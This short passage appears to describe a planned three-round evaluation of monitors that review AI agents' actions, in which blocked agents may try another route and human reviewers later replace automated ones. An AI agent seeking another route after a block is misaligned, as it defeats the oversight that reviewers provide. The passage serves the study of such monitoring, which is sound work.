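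The first round would treat each action separately. In the second, sessions would continue after a block, so agents could try another route and the reviewers' decisions would affect which actions appear in the log. The third would replace the reviewing programs with people, who get tired and notice things that no rule anticipates. They could judge the same actions safely, because the outcomes would already be known from the sandbox and nothing they approved would need to run.
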